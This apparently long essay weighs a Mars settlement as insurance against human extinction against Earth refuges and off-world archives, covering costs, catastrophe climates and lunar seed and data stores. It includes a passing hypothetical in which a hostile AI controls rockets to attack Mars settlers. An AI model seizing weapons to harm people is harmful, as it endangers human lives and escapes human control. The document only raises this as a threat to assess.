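Musk estimates that his proposed city of a million people on Mars would need about a million tonnes of cargo. Delivering it would cost $500 billion at $500 a kilogram, or $5 trillion at $5,000 a kilogram. Spread over 20 years, the lower figure is $25 billion a year, about the same as NASA's annual budget.

Neither sum includes transporting the passengers. If a ship holds 100 people, moving a million takes 10,000 landings, as many as the cargo needs, and doubles the transport bill. The whole project would then take about 140,000 launches, or 19 a day for 20 years. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* reports that Musk expects Starship to eventually lift more than a million tonnes a year. At a million tonnes a year, the launches would take 14 years.

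The cargo also has to be bought. An airliner costs very roughly $1,000 a kilogram, so a million tonnes of equipment at that price would cost $1 trillion. Space hardware usually costs far more. NASA spent about $2.2 billion building the one-tonne Perseverance rover and its spacecraft, around nine times what it paid for the launch. Cheap freight should lower hardware prices too, because, as Jones points out, engineers spend heavily on making spacecraft light. If weight mattered less, they could use heavier, sturdier and more ordinary parts.

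One tonne per person is also very little. Turyshev's settlement has 30 tonnes of equipment for each resident, so at that rate a million people would need 30 million tonnes. Musk's figure would cover about 3 per cent of that, and the city would have to make the rest. Each year 1.5 million tonnes of equipment would wear out, which is more than the original shipment. Importing 1 per cent of the replacements would cost $7.6 billion a year in freight at the low rate and $76 billion at the high one.

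### A settlement of 1,000

A smaller settlement costs less in total but far more per person. The table shows the cost of Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people, which starts with 30,000 tonnes of equipment and needs 1,510 tonnes of replacements a year, all from Earth. The low case assumes that freight costs $500 a kilogram and equipment $1,000 a kilogram, and the high case assumes ten times as much for each.

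| Cost in billions of dollars | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Freight for the first 30,000 tonnes | 15 | 150 |
| The equipment itself | 30 | 300 |
| Freight for 30 years of replacements | 23 | 227 |
| The replacements themselves | 45 | 453 |
| Total | 113 | 1,130 |

That is $113 million to $1.1 billion per resident, excluding the costs of carrying passengers, employing staff on Earth, and developing reactors and life support that nobody has built at this scale. After 20 years, the settlers would have imported more in replacements than they brought at the start. Local industry could reduce the figures in all four rows, but the factories would initially increase those in the first two.

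The low case is probably too low, because its replacements would cost $2.3 billion a year, less than the roughly $3 billion a year NASA spends on a space station with a crew of seven. In the high case, replacements would cost nearly $23 billion a year, close to NASA's whole budget. Even the low total is more than fifty times the $2 billion Turchin and Green estimate for a refuge submarine, and their estimate is too optimistic.

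### The plans announced in 2026

Musk said in February 2026 that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which he thought it could build in under ten years, compared with more than twenty for one on Mars. In July he hoped to take up to "tens of thousands" of people to a Moon base within a decade, according to *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026). He admitted that this was a rather outrageous number, given that only about a dozen people have ever been there.

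In August he told investors that robots would build factories on the Moon to make AI satellites, which an electromagnetic launcher would throw into space without rockets. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that the factories would probably make economic sense because launching from the Moon takes less fuel. He was wrong to call fuel the most expensive part of a launch, since it makes up only a small part of the price. But the Moon's weaker gravity does allow smaller rockets, or none at all. The factories could give a company a commercial reason to build industry on the Moon, but if robots did all the work, the factories would not keep any people alive there.

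NASA plans to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. In February 2026, it changed Artemis III to a test of docking with commercial landers, planned for mid-2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026). The first landing has moved to Artemis IV, which may use SpaceX's lander. China aims to land astronauts by 2030 and to work with Russia to finish the basic version of a research station near the lunar south pole by 2035, although its Chang'e-7 ice probe has already slipped to 2027. Both governments are planning bases for working crews without families.

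Such projects often miss their target dates. In 2017 Musk aimed to land cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and to send people in 2024. In 2019 the American government told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2024. Jones cites Musk's prediction that launch would cost $10 a pound ($22 a kilogram) by 2025, but launch on the Falcon 9 still costs more than 120 times as much. SpaceX does better with dates a few months away. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before it sold shares to the public, SpaceX expected Starship to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of the year, and deliveries began in September.

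That record suggests adding years to any date that depends on something nobody has done before. Fortune reported in June that traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20 per cent chance of sending people to Mars by 2030. SpaceX's prospectus set no date for a Mars colony.

### Who would pay?

SpaceX had revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025 and a net loss of $4.9 billion, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026). Its space business brought in $4 billion and spent $3 billion developing Starship. In SpaceX's first quarter as a public company, the space business lost $542 million and the AI business lost $1.257 billion. The company's total operating loss was only $143 million, which implies that Starlink, its satellite internet service, earned an operating profit of about $1.66 billion.

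At that rate Starlink makes $6.6 billion a year. If SpaceX spent all of it on freight to Mars at $5,000 a kilogram, it could deliver about 1,300 tonnes a year, which is not enough to replace what 1,000 settlers would wear out. At $500 a kilogram it could deliver 13,000 tonnes, enough for a settlement of that size to grow quickly, though someone else would have to buy the cargo.

SpaceX has told investors that money from its share sale would help pay for putting people on the Moon and Mars, according to Fortune (2026). Shareholders may be patient while Starlink and AI satellites promise a return, but a Mars settlement has no obvious export to Earth that would cover its freight. Musk himself has a strong incentive, because he receives the whole of a billion-share award only if SpaceX reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of a million people on Mars, according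 to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). The shares were worth $165 billion in June, enough to deliver a third of his million tonnes at $500 a kilogram, or 3 per cent at $5,000.

Settlers could pay part of the cost. In 2016 Musk hoped to reduce the cost of moving to Mars to about $200,000 per person, the price of a typical American house at the time. At $500 a kilogram, that would pay to transport 400 kilograms, including the traveller. Governments could pay for a base for science and prestige, as they do in Antarctica. Paying for extinction insurance is harder to justify to voters, because most of the benefit goes to people who have not been born.

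### Would cheap freight keep settlers dependent?

Settlers will make something locally only if that costs less than buying it on Earth and shipping it. For heavy, simple goods such as steel beams, the choice could depend on the freight rate. Beams that cost $2 a kilogram on Earth would cost $502 a kilogram delivered at the low rate and $5,002 at the high rate. A local steelworks that made beams for $1,000 a kilogram would therefore be worth running only at the high rate.

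Freight makes much less difference to the price of chips. A chip that weighs a gram and costs $5 on Earth would cost $5.50 delivered at the low rate and $10 at the high one. For $5.8 million, the starting price of the Japanese minimal fab, a settlement could import 580,000 of them even at the high rate. Settlers trying to save money would therefore keep importing chips, the part whose loss is most likely to stop their machines. A city on the Moon would have even less reason to make its own, because ships can reach it within days and don't have to wait up to 26 months for a launch window, as ships to Mars do.

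Expensive freight would not solve the problem, because too few people and machines would arrive to support industry. The settlement needs both cheap freight to grow and a deliberate policy of making things locally at a loss. A tax on imports could protect the steelworks, but the chip plant would need a direct subsidy. The residents or a sponsor on Earth would have to pay, for a benefit that appears only if deliveries stop. Musk's award does not encourage local production, because its condition is a permanent population of a million, which a colony could meet while importing all its chips and medicines.

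Cheap freight makes it easier to build up stocks. In the low case, ten years of replacement equipment for 1,000 people would cost about $23 billion, including delivery. Such a reserve would protect settlers if a rocket were grounded or a supplier went bankrupt, which are both more likely than a global catastrophe. The Planetary Society reports that Musk intends to wind down the Falcon rockets once Starship flies reliably, which would leave SpaceX with only one kind of launcher. If a fault grounded Starship for a single Mars window, settlers would wait more than four years between deliveries.

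## Would Earth after a catastrophe still be more habitable than Mars?

Even on a low estimate, a Mars settlement of 1,000 people would cost more than $100 million per resident. Critics object that the residents would be worse off than the survivors of almost any disaster on Earth. The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue this in their book *A City on Mars*. *The Biologist* quotes their claim that even after a ruined climate, a nuclear war and an invasion of monsters, Earth "would still be better than Mars".

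### What a catastrophe would leave in place

Air pressure on Mars is about 600 pascals, less than a hundredth of Earth's, so anyone outdoors needs a pressure suit as well as oxygen. In Today, Explained's *Living on Mars would suck* (2025), the astrophysicist Adam Becker says that a person without a suit would suffocate while the saliva boiled off their tongue. A disaster on Earth might fill the air with smoke, dust or germs, but people could still breathe it through a filter. Even burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1 per cent of its oxygen.

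Earth's air also shields people from radiation. About 10 tonnes of it lie above each square metre of ground, compared with 0.16 tonnes on Mars, where settlers would have to add 6.3 tonnes of soil per square metre to meet Turyshev's target. Earth's gravity would stay the same, so children could grow up without the unknown effects of living at 38 per cent of normal weight.

Water would be easier to get on Earth than on Mars. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, while extracting a kilogram of water from Martian soil that is 5 per cent ice takes at least 3.2 kilowatt-hours. Martian soil also contains perchlorates, salts that harm the thyroid, as The Common Reader's *When Worlds Collide, or Not* points out. Farmland on Earth might be frozen or contaminated after a disaster, but much of it would still have the nutrients and microbes that crops need.

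Mars has no warehouses or scrapyards to salvage from, and each settler in Turyshev's analysis would need 30 tonnes of equipment. On Earth, the fewer people survived, the more goods there would be for each of them. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) puts the world's food stores at about nine months' supply. If one person in a hundred survived and the stores were intact, each survivor would have 75 years' food, much more than they could eat before it spoiled.

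### Earth after five catastrophes

The table compares Mars today with Earth in the worst years after each disaster. For disasters that cool Earth, the temperatures are rough because they come from subtracting published estimates of the cooling from a pre-industrial average of 15°C. The middle of a continent would be colder than the average, and coasts would be milder.

| Place | Average temperature | Main dangers outdoors | Industry left |
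|---|---|---|---|
| Mars today | −60°C | Almost no air, cosmic rays | Only what settlers bring or build |
| Earth after a dinosaur-killing asteroid | −9 to 1°C | Cold, darkness, famine | Some, far from the impact |
| Earth after a US–Russian nuclear war | About 0°C | Cold, famine, fallout, later ultraviolet light | Much of it in countries not attacked |
| Earth after a supervolcano | Below 13°C, but probably warmer than after the asteroid | Ash, cold, poor harvests | Most of it outside the ash |
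| Earth after extreme warming | About 30°C | Heat, drought, floods | Most of it, some in the wrong places |
| Earth after a worst-case pandemic | 15°C | The germ | Nearly all, with few people to run it |

The asteroid figures come from two recent simulations listed by Rodiouchkina, Goderis and colleagues (2025) in *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction*. In one, the Earth cools by 14°C in the first four years, and in the other by 24°C in the first year and a half. Both assume that the impact released 325 billion tonnes of sulphur, which forms a haze that reflects sunlight. Rodiouchkina and colleagues used the sulphur left in rocks from the time of the impact to estimate that it released about 67 billion tonnes, which suggests a milder winter.

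But less sulphur might not have saved the plants. Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023), in *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, calculated that dust alone could cool the planet by up to 15°C and stop photosynthesis for almost two years, but *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* (2016) found enough light for plants on land throughout. If the 2023 result is right, the world's food stores could keep about three in eight people alive for two years, but only if the food were shared perfectly.

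The oceans would probably not freeze over. Fu, Abbot and colleagues (2024), in *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth*, simulated a similar impact in a pre-industrial climate. Sea ice spread from 5.5 to 20 per cent of the globe in about a decade and then retreated, because the deep ocean still held heat. In an ice-age climate, sea ice covered 97 per cent of the globe within nine years of the same impact. An asteroid about half a kilometre across would have a much smaller effect. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* (2025) projects up to 4°C of cooling, 15 per cent less rain or snow and 36 per cent less plant growth on land.

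Global Village Space's *Scientists outline nuclear winter scenario* reports a simulation of nuclear war in which 150 million tonnes of soot cool the air by over 15°C and cut maize production by as much as 80 per cent. The amount of soot is the weakest assumption. Jehn notes that estimates of how well modern cities would burn range from so low that nuclear winter would be impossible to so high that it would be certain. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) adds that uncertainty grows at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society.

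As the soot cleared, sunlight would become dangerous, because the war would also have destroyed much of the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35 six to ten years after the war. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 "extreme". At 35, the palest skin would burn in about three to six minutes and the darkest in 17 to 29. Clothes and a hat block most ultraviolet light, but blocking cosmic rays on Mars takes metres of soil.

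The effects of a supervolcano are harder to quantify. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* reports that land cooled by 1.9°C after the 1815 eruption of Tambora, and a supervolcanic eruption would be much larger. But Fu and colleagues note that the dinosaur-killing asteroid released orders of magnitude more sulphur than any known eruption. They also cite studies in which the ocean cools to freezing only after decades to centuries of continuous eruptions like that of Toba, a supervolcano that erupted 74,000 years ago. Metzger suggests that solar power stations in orbit could beam energy through the ash, so space industry might help people on Earth survive without anyone moving to Mars.

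The figure for extreme warming comes from Fu and colleagues' simulation with four times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, in which the temperature averages 30.5°C. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) describes another model in which low clouds break up at a slightly higher carbon dioxide level, adding a further 8°C. Parts of the tropics could then become deadly without cooling, but people could move towards the poles. A pandemic would not change the climate. The same paper cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, but the land remained as habitable as before.

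### The case for a shelter on Earth

The Weinersmiths also argue that more can go wrong on Mars, because settlers would need complicated machines every hour of their lives, while survivors on Earth could fall back on simple tools. Wikipedia's article on *A City on Mars* quotes the book as saying that staying alive on Earth takes "fire and a pointy stick". According to a passage in *Mars as a refuge for humanity*, a badly warmed Earth would still be the only world in the solar system where someone could run around naked for ten minutes and live.

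Becker goes further, saying that Earth will always be the better option "no matter what happens to Earth", even after another dinosaur-killing asteroid (quoted in *If Elon Musk Wants To Live On Mars*). In *The Mars Delusion*, Wismayer (2026) criticises the idea of Mars as a lifeboat. According to Longreads, he also considers the psychological toll of living on a hostile and very boring planet, which is not in the table.

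Almost any shelter that would work on Mars could work on Earth with less equipment, because it would not need a pressure shell to hold in air, four metres of soil to shield against cosmic rays, or a rocket to deliver spare parts. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) similarly argues that if people could make another planet habitable, it would be more feasible to use that ability to repair the Earth.

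This is a strong argument that survivors would be better off on Earth, but it does not show that anyone there would survive. A disease, for example, could kill everyone while leaving the air and stored supplies intact.

### Germs, pursuers and a brighter Sun

An engineered pathogen could have that effect, and Mars would offer real protection. The journey takes six to nine months, so people would notice a disease that killed within weeks long before a ship landed. A slower one might get through. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a "stealth" scenario in which a germ infects most of humanity before people fall ill. Launch windows come 26 months apart, so if a germ spread unnoticed for 13 months, there would be about an even chance of a window opening in that time, and if it spread unnoticed for 26 months, one would be certain to open. The settlers might still have time to isolate the passengers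 if people on Earth started dying during the journey.

The case for Earth is weaker after a release of mirror bacteria, because they might remain in the soil and air after killing everyone outside. In 2024, a group of biologists warned that such bacteria could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. A refuge would then have to grow its own food and stay sealed indefinitely, like a Mars habitat. Its residents could go outside in a light suit with filtered air, but each return might bring in bacteria, a risk that settlers on Mars would not face.

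Even then, residents of the refuge on Earth would have a large advantage, because they could collect chips, motors and medical equipment from abandoned cities and sterilise them. Mars settlers would have no such spares, so Mars would be the better refuge only if its industry could already make everything they needed.

Distance would also protect settlers from people who wanted to kill every survivor but had no rockets. Attackers with rockets, or a hostile AI that controlled them, would be more dangerous because a missile doesn't need to slow down to land. Anything that falls to Mars from space without braking arrives at about 5 kilometres per second or more, with at least three times the energy of its own weight in TNT, minus what it loses to the thin air. The settlement could see an attack coming months ahead, but unlike a submarine on Earth, it could not move or easily hide its nine hectares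 of warm radiators.

The Sun's brightening is the one case in which Earth must eventually become less habitable than Mars. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that it will make Earth uninhabitable for animals within several billion years, and the change will matter much sooner than that. According to Fu and colleagues, sunlight was about 6 per cent weaker 720 million years ago, which implies a rise of roughly 0.8 per cent every 100 million years.

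That leaves plenty of time. Turyshev calculates that adding a billion tonnes of gas a year to the Martian atmosphere would take about 3,900 years to raise its pressure by one millibar. At that rate, reaching Earth's pressure would take about 4 million years, even if none of the gas escaped, and Mars would still need oxygen and warmth. Engineers with that much time and industry could also shade the Earth, and blocking 1 per cent of sunlight would cancel more than 100 million years of brightening. The Sun's brightening is therefore a reason to be able to leave Earth one day, but it isn't urgent.

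### What distance and independence offer

Supporters of settlement can accept nearly everything in the table. Their best reply is that a backup must be separate from Earth and able to last without it, but need not be a pleasant place to live. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars as a "lifeboat" from which people could repopulate the Earth after a disaster. On this view, the settlers would also benefit from Earth's better conditions by returning once it was safe, though they would need working ships.

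Distance also makes it harder for anyone on Earth to interfere with a settlement on Mars. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1968, when writing about interstellar travel, that a space colony would be totally independent of its home government, and *Mars* (2021) applies his argument to Mars. Unlike a refuge on Earth, a Mars colony would not be exposed to officials emptying its stores in a lesser emergency or frightened crowds forcing their way in.

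A distant colony could still depend on Earth, and even Metzger, who supports settling Mars, concedes that colonies there would not provide a buffer while they did. The Weinersmiths conclude that anyone who wants a Mars settlement that can outlive Earth should first make sure Earth survives for a very long time. They also argue, in a passage quoted in SFRA Review's *A City on Mars* (2025), that an independent nation in space would require something like a harmonious Earth.

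Turyshev's rule is that a settlement has no advantage as insurance if it costs more than a refuge on Earth and is no more likely to carry humanity through. The $113 billion for a settlement of 1,000 people would buy about 18 new American missile submarines at $6 billion each, which would carry nearly 2,800 people at 155 per submarine. Converting them into refuges would add to the cost, and they could stay at sea for only about five years, but they could be ready much sooner than the settlement.

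### Could a refuge on Earth stay isolated?

A refuge on Earth can have thick walls, its own power and years of food, but its residents can always open the door. They might leave because of boredom, a sick parent or a false belief that the danger has passed. On Mars, nobody could leave between launch windows. This is probably the best argument for distance, since the settlement's isolation wouldn't depend on people following rules for decades.

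Rotating crews could provide much of the same protection. Suppose three refuges each stay sealed for two years at a time, with their crew changes staggered eight months apart. At any moment, at least one refuge would have been closed for at least 16 months. A germ that spread unnoticed for less than 16 months would therefore miss at least one refuge, whereas a germ that spread unnoticed for 13 months would have an even chance of being carried on a launch to Mars. The refuges would have to quarantine deliveries as strictly as crews, and none could open early, even for a family emergency.

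Crews could rotate through a refuge on Earth, so no one would have to spend a lifetime inside or have children there before a catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the crews would need enough men and women of childbearing age to rebuild the population, or stored embryos or sperm to add to their numbers. Mars settlers could not rotate so easily, and they would have to raise children in low gravity from the start.

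Governments have done something similar for decades. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1969, and American crews have lived at the South Pole since the 1950s, cut off by the weather for most of each winter. These examples show that people will accept isolation for months and that a state will pay for it over several generations. But neither crew has had to stay sealed in for two years, and both do work their governments value every day.

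A refuge on Earth kept only for a catastrophe would be much easier to defund than a Mars settlement. After thirty years without a catastrophe, a government could close the refuge without harming anyone alive, while closing the settlement would mean bringing its people home or letting them die. A refuge would be more likely to last if it also did useful work that didn't require visitors, such as polar research, seed storage or testing life support for spacecraft.

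## What could archives of seeds, genomes and knowledge beyond Earth preserve?

An archive has no residents to supply with air and food, so it could weigh only a few kilograms. But it helps only if someone can find it, reach it, read it and use what it contains.

Musk proposed archives beyond Earth on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the American magazine Tablet. Punto Informatico's *Il backup dell'umanità?* reports that he suggested storing perhaps all of Earth's knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. He took the idea from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which scholars preserve knowledge to shorten the dark age after an empire falls. According to the Russian site SecurityLab, he fears that if civilisation collapses before people settle other planets, the next chance could be several thousand years away.

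Reports disagree about how Elon Musk would store the knowledge. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) reports that he mentioned engraving microscopic text on stone by laser, but SecurityLab and Punto Informatico report that he named no method. SpaceX has announced no launch date or budget for an archive.

### What lasts and what decays

The possible materials differ enormously in how long they last. Most of the longer lifetimes below come from extrapolating short tests.

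| Material | What it holds | Estimated lifetime | What destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory and hard drives | Digital files | Years to decades without power | Leaking charge, radiation, seized parts |
| Etched nickel | Tiny pages or digital marks | Thousands of years or more | Micrometeorites, acid, melting |
| Quartz glass | Digital files | 13.8 billion years at 190°C | Shattering, melting |
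| DNA sealed in glass beads | Genomes or coded data | 2 million years at −18°C | Heat, water |
| Dried seeds | Living plants | Decades to centuries at −18°C | Warmth, damp |
| Frozen animal cells | Living cells | Thousands of years at −196°C on Earth | Thawing, radiation |

The figure for quartz glass comes from the University of Southampton in England. Researchers there use a laser to make tiny marks inside the glass and store data in the marks' position, size and orientation. They heated the marks, measured how fast they faded, and calculated how long they would last at lower temperatures. The calculation can't account for a crack or a falling rock, but the glass would still be useful to survivors if it lasted only a billionth as long as predicted.

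An archive on the Moon would be safe from rain, rust and quakes strong enough to bury it, but on the surface it would be exposed to extreme temperatures and micrometeorites. Near the equator, the temperature swings from about 120°C at noon to below −130°C at night. Micrometeorites wear away exposed rock at roughly a millimetre per million years, and at that rate a bare nickel sheet 40 micrometres thick would last about 40,000 years. Burying the archive under a metre of soil would remove nearly all of the temperature swing and stop most of the small impacts.

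### The lunar libraries

The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, has sent several archives into space. Its first, a quartz disc holding Isaac Asimov's Foundation trilogy, left Earth in February 2018 aboard the Tesla car that SpaceX launched on a test flight. The car now orbits the Sun, and astronomers who simulated its path found about a 6 per cent chance that it will hit the Earth within a million years. Nobody on Earth could realistically retrieve the disc, and any archive in deep space would have the same problem.

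The foundation's first lunar library, a stack of 25 nickel sheets weighing about 100 grams, travelled on the Israeli lander Beresheet in 2019. The top four sheets carried about 60,000 tiny images of pages, readable through a microscope, including instructions for decoding the rest. The other 21 held about 100 gigabytes of compressed digital data, including the English Wikipedia.

Beresheet crashed. The foundation thinks the nickel probably survived, whole or in pieces, but nobody has checked. The lander also carried human DNA and dried tardigrades, microscopic animals known for their toughness. In a later experiment, researchers fired frozen tardigrades from a gun and found that none survived impacts much faster than 900 metres a second, which is about the speed at which Beresheet hit the ground.

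The foundation put another library on the American lander Peregrine, which leaked propellant and burned up in the Earth's atmosphere in January 2024. A month later, an archive reached the Moon's surface on a lander built by Intuitive Machines. The lander tipped over but stayed largely intact. One of these three lunar libraries therefore made a soft landing, a success rate that is tolerable for copies weighing 100 grams, though it would be poor if there were only one precious archive.

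Transport costs would not be the main obstacle for archives like these. Punto Informatico cites Alexander Wyglinski, a professor of electrical engineering, who put the cost of taking a tonne into space at more than $900,000. Delivery to the Moon currently costs far more, but even at the $1.2 million per kilogram that Peregrine's maker has advertised, sending a 100-gram library would cost $120,000. Punto Informatico also warns that electronics would have to survive radiation and extreme temperatures, which would matter for an archive that transmits its contents but not for one etched in metal.

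### Seeds and frozen cells

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008, is the obvious comparison on Earth. It keeps more than 1.3 million samples of crop seeds at −18°C, more than 100 metres inside an Arctic mountain. If the cooling failed, the frozen ground would keep the seeds a few degrees below zero. In 2016, water ran into the entrance tunnel after unusually warm weather, but froze before it reached the seeds. Norway later rebuilt the tunnel.

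Researchers have already used the vault to restore one collection. After losing access to their seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war, they withdrew duplicates in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and began returning fresh seed two years later. They had ships, farmland and trained staff. Seed banks need trained staff even in normal times to test the seeds and grow new ones when too few germinate.

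Colder storage could make an unattended seed bank more practical. American researchers estimated that half of a batch of fresh lettuce seeds would still germinate after about 500 years in the vapour above liquid nitrogen, and after 3,400 years in the liquid, at −196°C. But many tropical seeds, including cocoa and mango, die when they dry out, so a bank has to freeze tissue from those plants instead.

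In 2021, the engineer Jekan Thanga and colleagues at the University of Arizona proposed a lunar "ark" that would store seeds, spores, sperm and eggs from 6.7 million species inside lava tubes, tunnels left when molten rock drained away. They calculated that sending 50 samples from each species would take about 250 rocket launches. Solar panels on the surface would power refrigerators that keep seeds at −180°C and cells at −196°C. Metal parts can jam or stick together in such cold, so the team suggested using magnets to float the shelves.

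Collecting the samples might be harder than launching them, because biologists have described only about two million species. The tubes may also be warmer than the roughly −25°C the designers assumed. In 2022, researchers calculated that the shaded parts of a pit near the lunar equator stay at about 17°C. If the refrigerators failed there, the seeds would be far warmer than in Svalbard.

In 2024, Mary Hagedorn of the Smithsonian Institution and colleagues proposed storing frozen animal skin cells in craters near the Moon's poles, starting with cells from a small reef fish called the starry goby. Some of these craters never receive direct sunlight and stay below −196°C all year, so the cells would stay frozen without power or staff. On Earth, frozen cells need regular deliveries of liquid nitrogen, and a few weeks' neglect could destroy a collection.

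Cosmic rays would still reach the cells in permanent shadow. A living cell repairs most radiation damage, but a frozen one can't, so the damage accumulates. A dose of about 2 to 4 grays (joules absorbed per kilogram) leaves roughly 37 per cent of mammalian cells alive, and each further dose of that size leaves roughly 37 per cent of the survivors. Natural radiation on Earth takes 2,000 to 4,000 years to deliver 2 to 4 grays. On the Moon's surface, where China's Chang'e-4 lander measured about 0.116 grays a year, it would take 17 to 35 years.

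Cosmic rays include heavy particles that do more harm per gray, so the real time could be shorter. A lunar cell store would therefore need several metres of soil on top, and robots would have to dig at temperatures few machines can withstand. Dry material lasts longer. Many cereal seeds can survive 200 grays, a dose that would take about 1,700 years to build up on the bare lunar surface. Japanese researchers who kept freeze-dried mouse sperm on the International Space Station estimated that it could remain usable there for about 200 years.

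Even perfectly preserved animal cells can produce a new animal only if living animals of the same or a closely related species provide eggs and carry the pregnancy. In 2020, American scientists produced a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988, using eggs from domestic ferrets and a domestic ferret as the surrogate mother. Human embryos would also need a womb.

A written genome lasts longer than a cell but is even harder to use. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte. Biologists have made a complete bacterial genome from a computer file, but they had to put it into an existing bacterium for it to function, and nobody can yet make an animal from a file.

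### Who could retrieve an archive?

Survivors would get more from copies on Earth than from copies on the Moon. Farmers whose crops had failed would need seed before the next planting season, and they could reach Svalbard by boat if they knew where to go, but not the Moon. A civilisation able to fetch a lunar library would already have rockets, computers and precise machine tools, and would have relearned much of what the library contained. SecurityLab notes that the Arch Mission Foundation also plans to put archives on Earth.

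A transmitter could send a lunar archive to Earth without a rocket. At a million bits a second, 100 gigabytes would take just over nine days. Survivors would need a dish, a receiver and a working computer, and the transmitter would have to outlast the collapse. Musk puts the decline after Rome at about 500 years. After that long, a plutonium battery, which loses half its power every 88 years, would have 2 per cent left. A transmitter could help people who still had radios a decade after a war, but probably not their distant descendants. Alternatively, residents of a lunar settlement could read the archive and answer questions.

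InternetUA points out that preserving digital files is not enough, because later readers would also need devices, software and documentation. The nickel libraries partly solve this problem by starting with visible pages. Readers would need a microscope that magnifies at least 100 times, which Dutch lens makers could make in the 1670s. They would also have to understand the language and know that a dull metal disc was worth examining.

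An archive can replace lost instructions, but not the workers or money needed to carry them out. Roman instructions for aqueducts survived the period when, according to Musk, Europe lost the ability to build them. Monks copied a manual by the Roman architect Vitruvius that described aqueducts throughout the Middle Ages. Western Europe seems to have lacked large cities that needed so much water, governments that could pay for it, and trained builders more than it lacked the text.

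Skilled work also involves knowledge that nobody writes down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one, but readers of an archive would have nobody to ask.

Musk expects civilisation to rise again as long as a core of people survives, according to InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026). If he is right, an archive would affect how fast civilisation recovers, but not whether it does. A faster recovery would matter little to Hanson, who accepts a slow one, but a great deal to Jebari, who thinks a slow one is dangerous.

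### Would a stored AI model help?

A reader could ask an AI model to explain a passage in simpler words, translate it, or adapt a recipe for fertiliser to the materials at hand. People who can't read could talk to the model. This would replace part of the contact with experts that Collins's laboratories needed, though learners would still have to practise with real tools.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that could run on a settlement's own servers, is easy to store. Its compressed file takes up 1.4 terabytes. The Southampton researchers have written data into glass at about 230 kilobytes a second, and at that speed recording the file would take roughly 70 days. If the file were stored on nickel sheets like those in the first lunar library, the sheets would weigh a little over a kilogram.

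Using the file is much harder, because a model is a set of numbers that is useless without a computer to run it. A person doing Kimi's calculations by hand, at one operation every ten seconds, would need 66,000 years to produce one token. Survivors could not run the model until they had rebuilt the computer industry to about the level of the early 1990s, and by then they would have solved most of the problems they needed it for.

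The archive would therefore have to include working computers, which last decades rather than centuries even with plenty of spares. People could query a server on the Moon by radio, but it would need steady power and someone to replace its parts. A refuge on Earth would be a better place for it. Smaller models with a few billion parameters already run on ordinary laptops, so a refuge could keep several sealed laptops with solar panels at little cost. These models would contain less information and make more mistakes, and users could not check their answers online, so the refuge should also keep printed manuals.

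According to the Chinese site Huxiu, Musk is unsure how robust digital intelligence is and thinks humans should remain as its backstop. This suggests building an archive in stages, starting with plain pages, followed by instructions for making a reading device and then a computer, and ending with the AI model. Readers could then use whatever their technology allowed.

### A message to a later species

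If every human died, an archive could still inform a later species. In 2018, Turchin and David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after disasters, proposed preserving human DNA and a record of our culture for about 100 million years. They hope the next civilisation on Earth could use the archive to recreate humans and their culture. They would bury the data beneath the Moon's surface and mark the place with a large geometric figure made of small craters or trenches. To save money, the archive could travel as extra cargo on landers already going to the Moon.

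The figure would have to be large. The naked eye can't make out anything on the Moon less than about 110 kilometres across. A telescope with a 10-centimetre lens can distinguish details about 2 kilometres across, so astronomers could recognise a figure tens of kilometres wide long before they could fly there.

If an archive were found after 100 million years, its frozen seeds and cells would be long dead. Lettuce seeds in liquid nitrogen have an estimated half-life of only about 3,400 years. Only writing in glass or metal has a realistic chance of lasting that long, and its readers would know no human language. In 2024, a University of Southampton group stored a human genome in a quartz disc, with pictures of the chemical elements and the structure of DNA to help readers decode it. The disc is kept in an archive in an Austrian salt mine.

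A message of this kind would not reduce the risk of human extinction. It would mainly benefit the species that found it, unless that species could and would recreate humans from a description. Turchin and Denkenberger also want the archive to explain how humanity died out, if possible with a recording that continues until the end. This explanation may be the archive's most useful content, because a later civilisation could act on a warning about a weapon or a germ without knowing how to recreate humans.

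## Could machines raise people from stored embryos?

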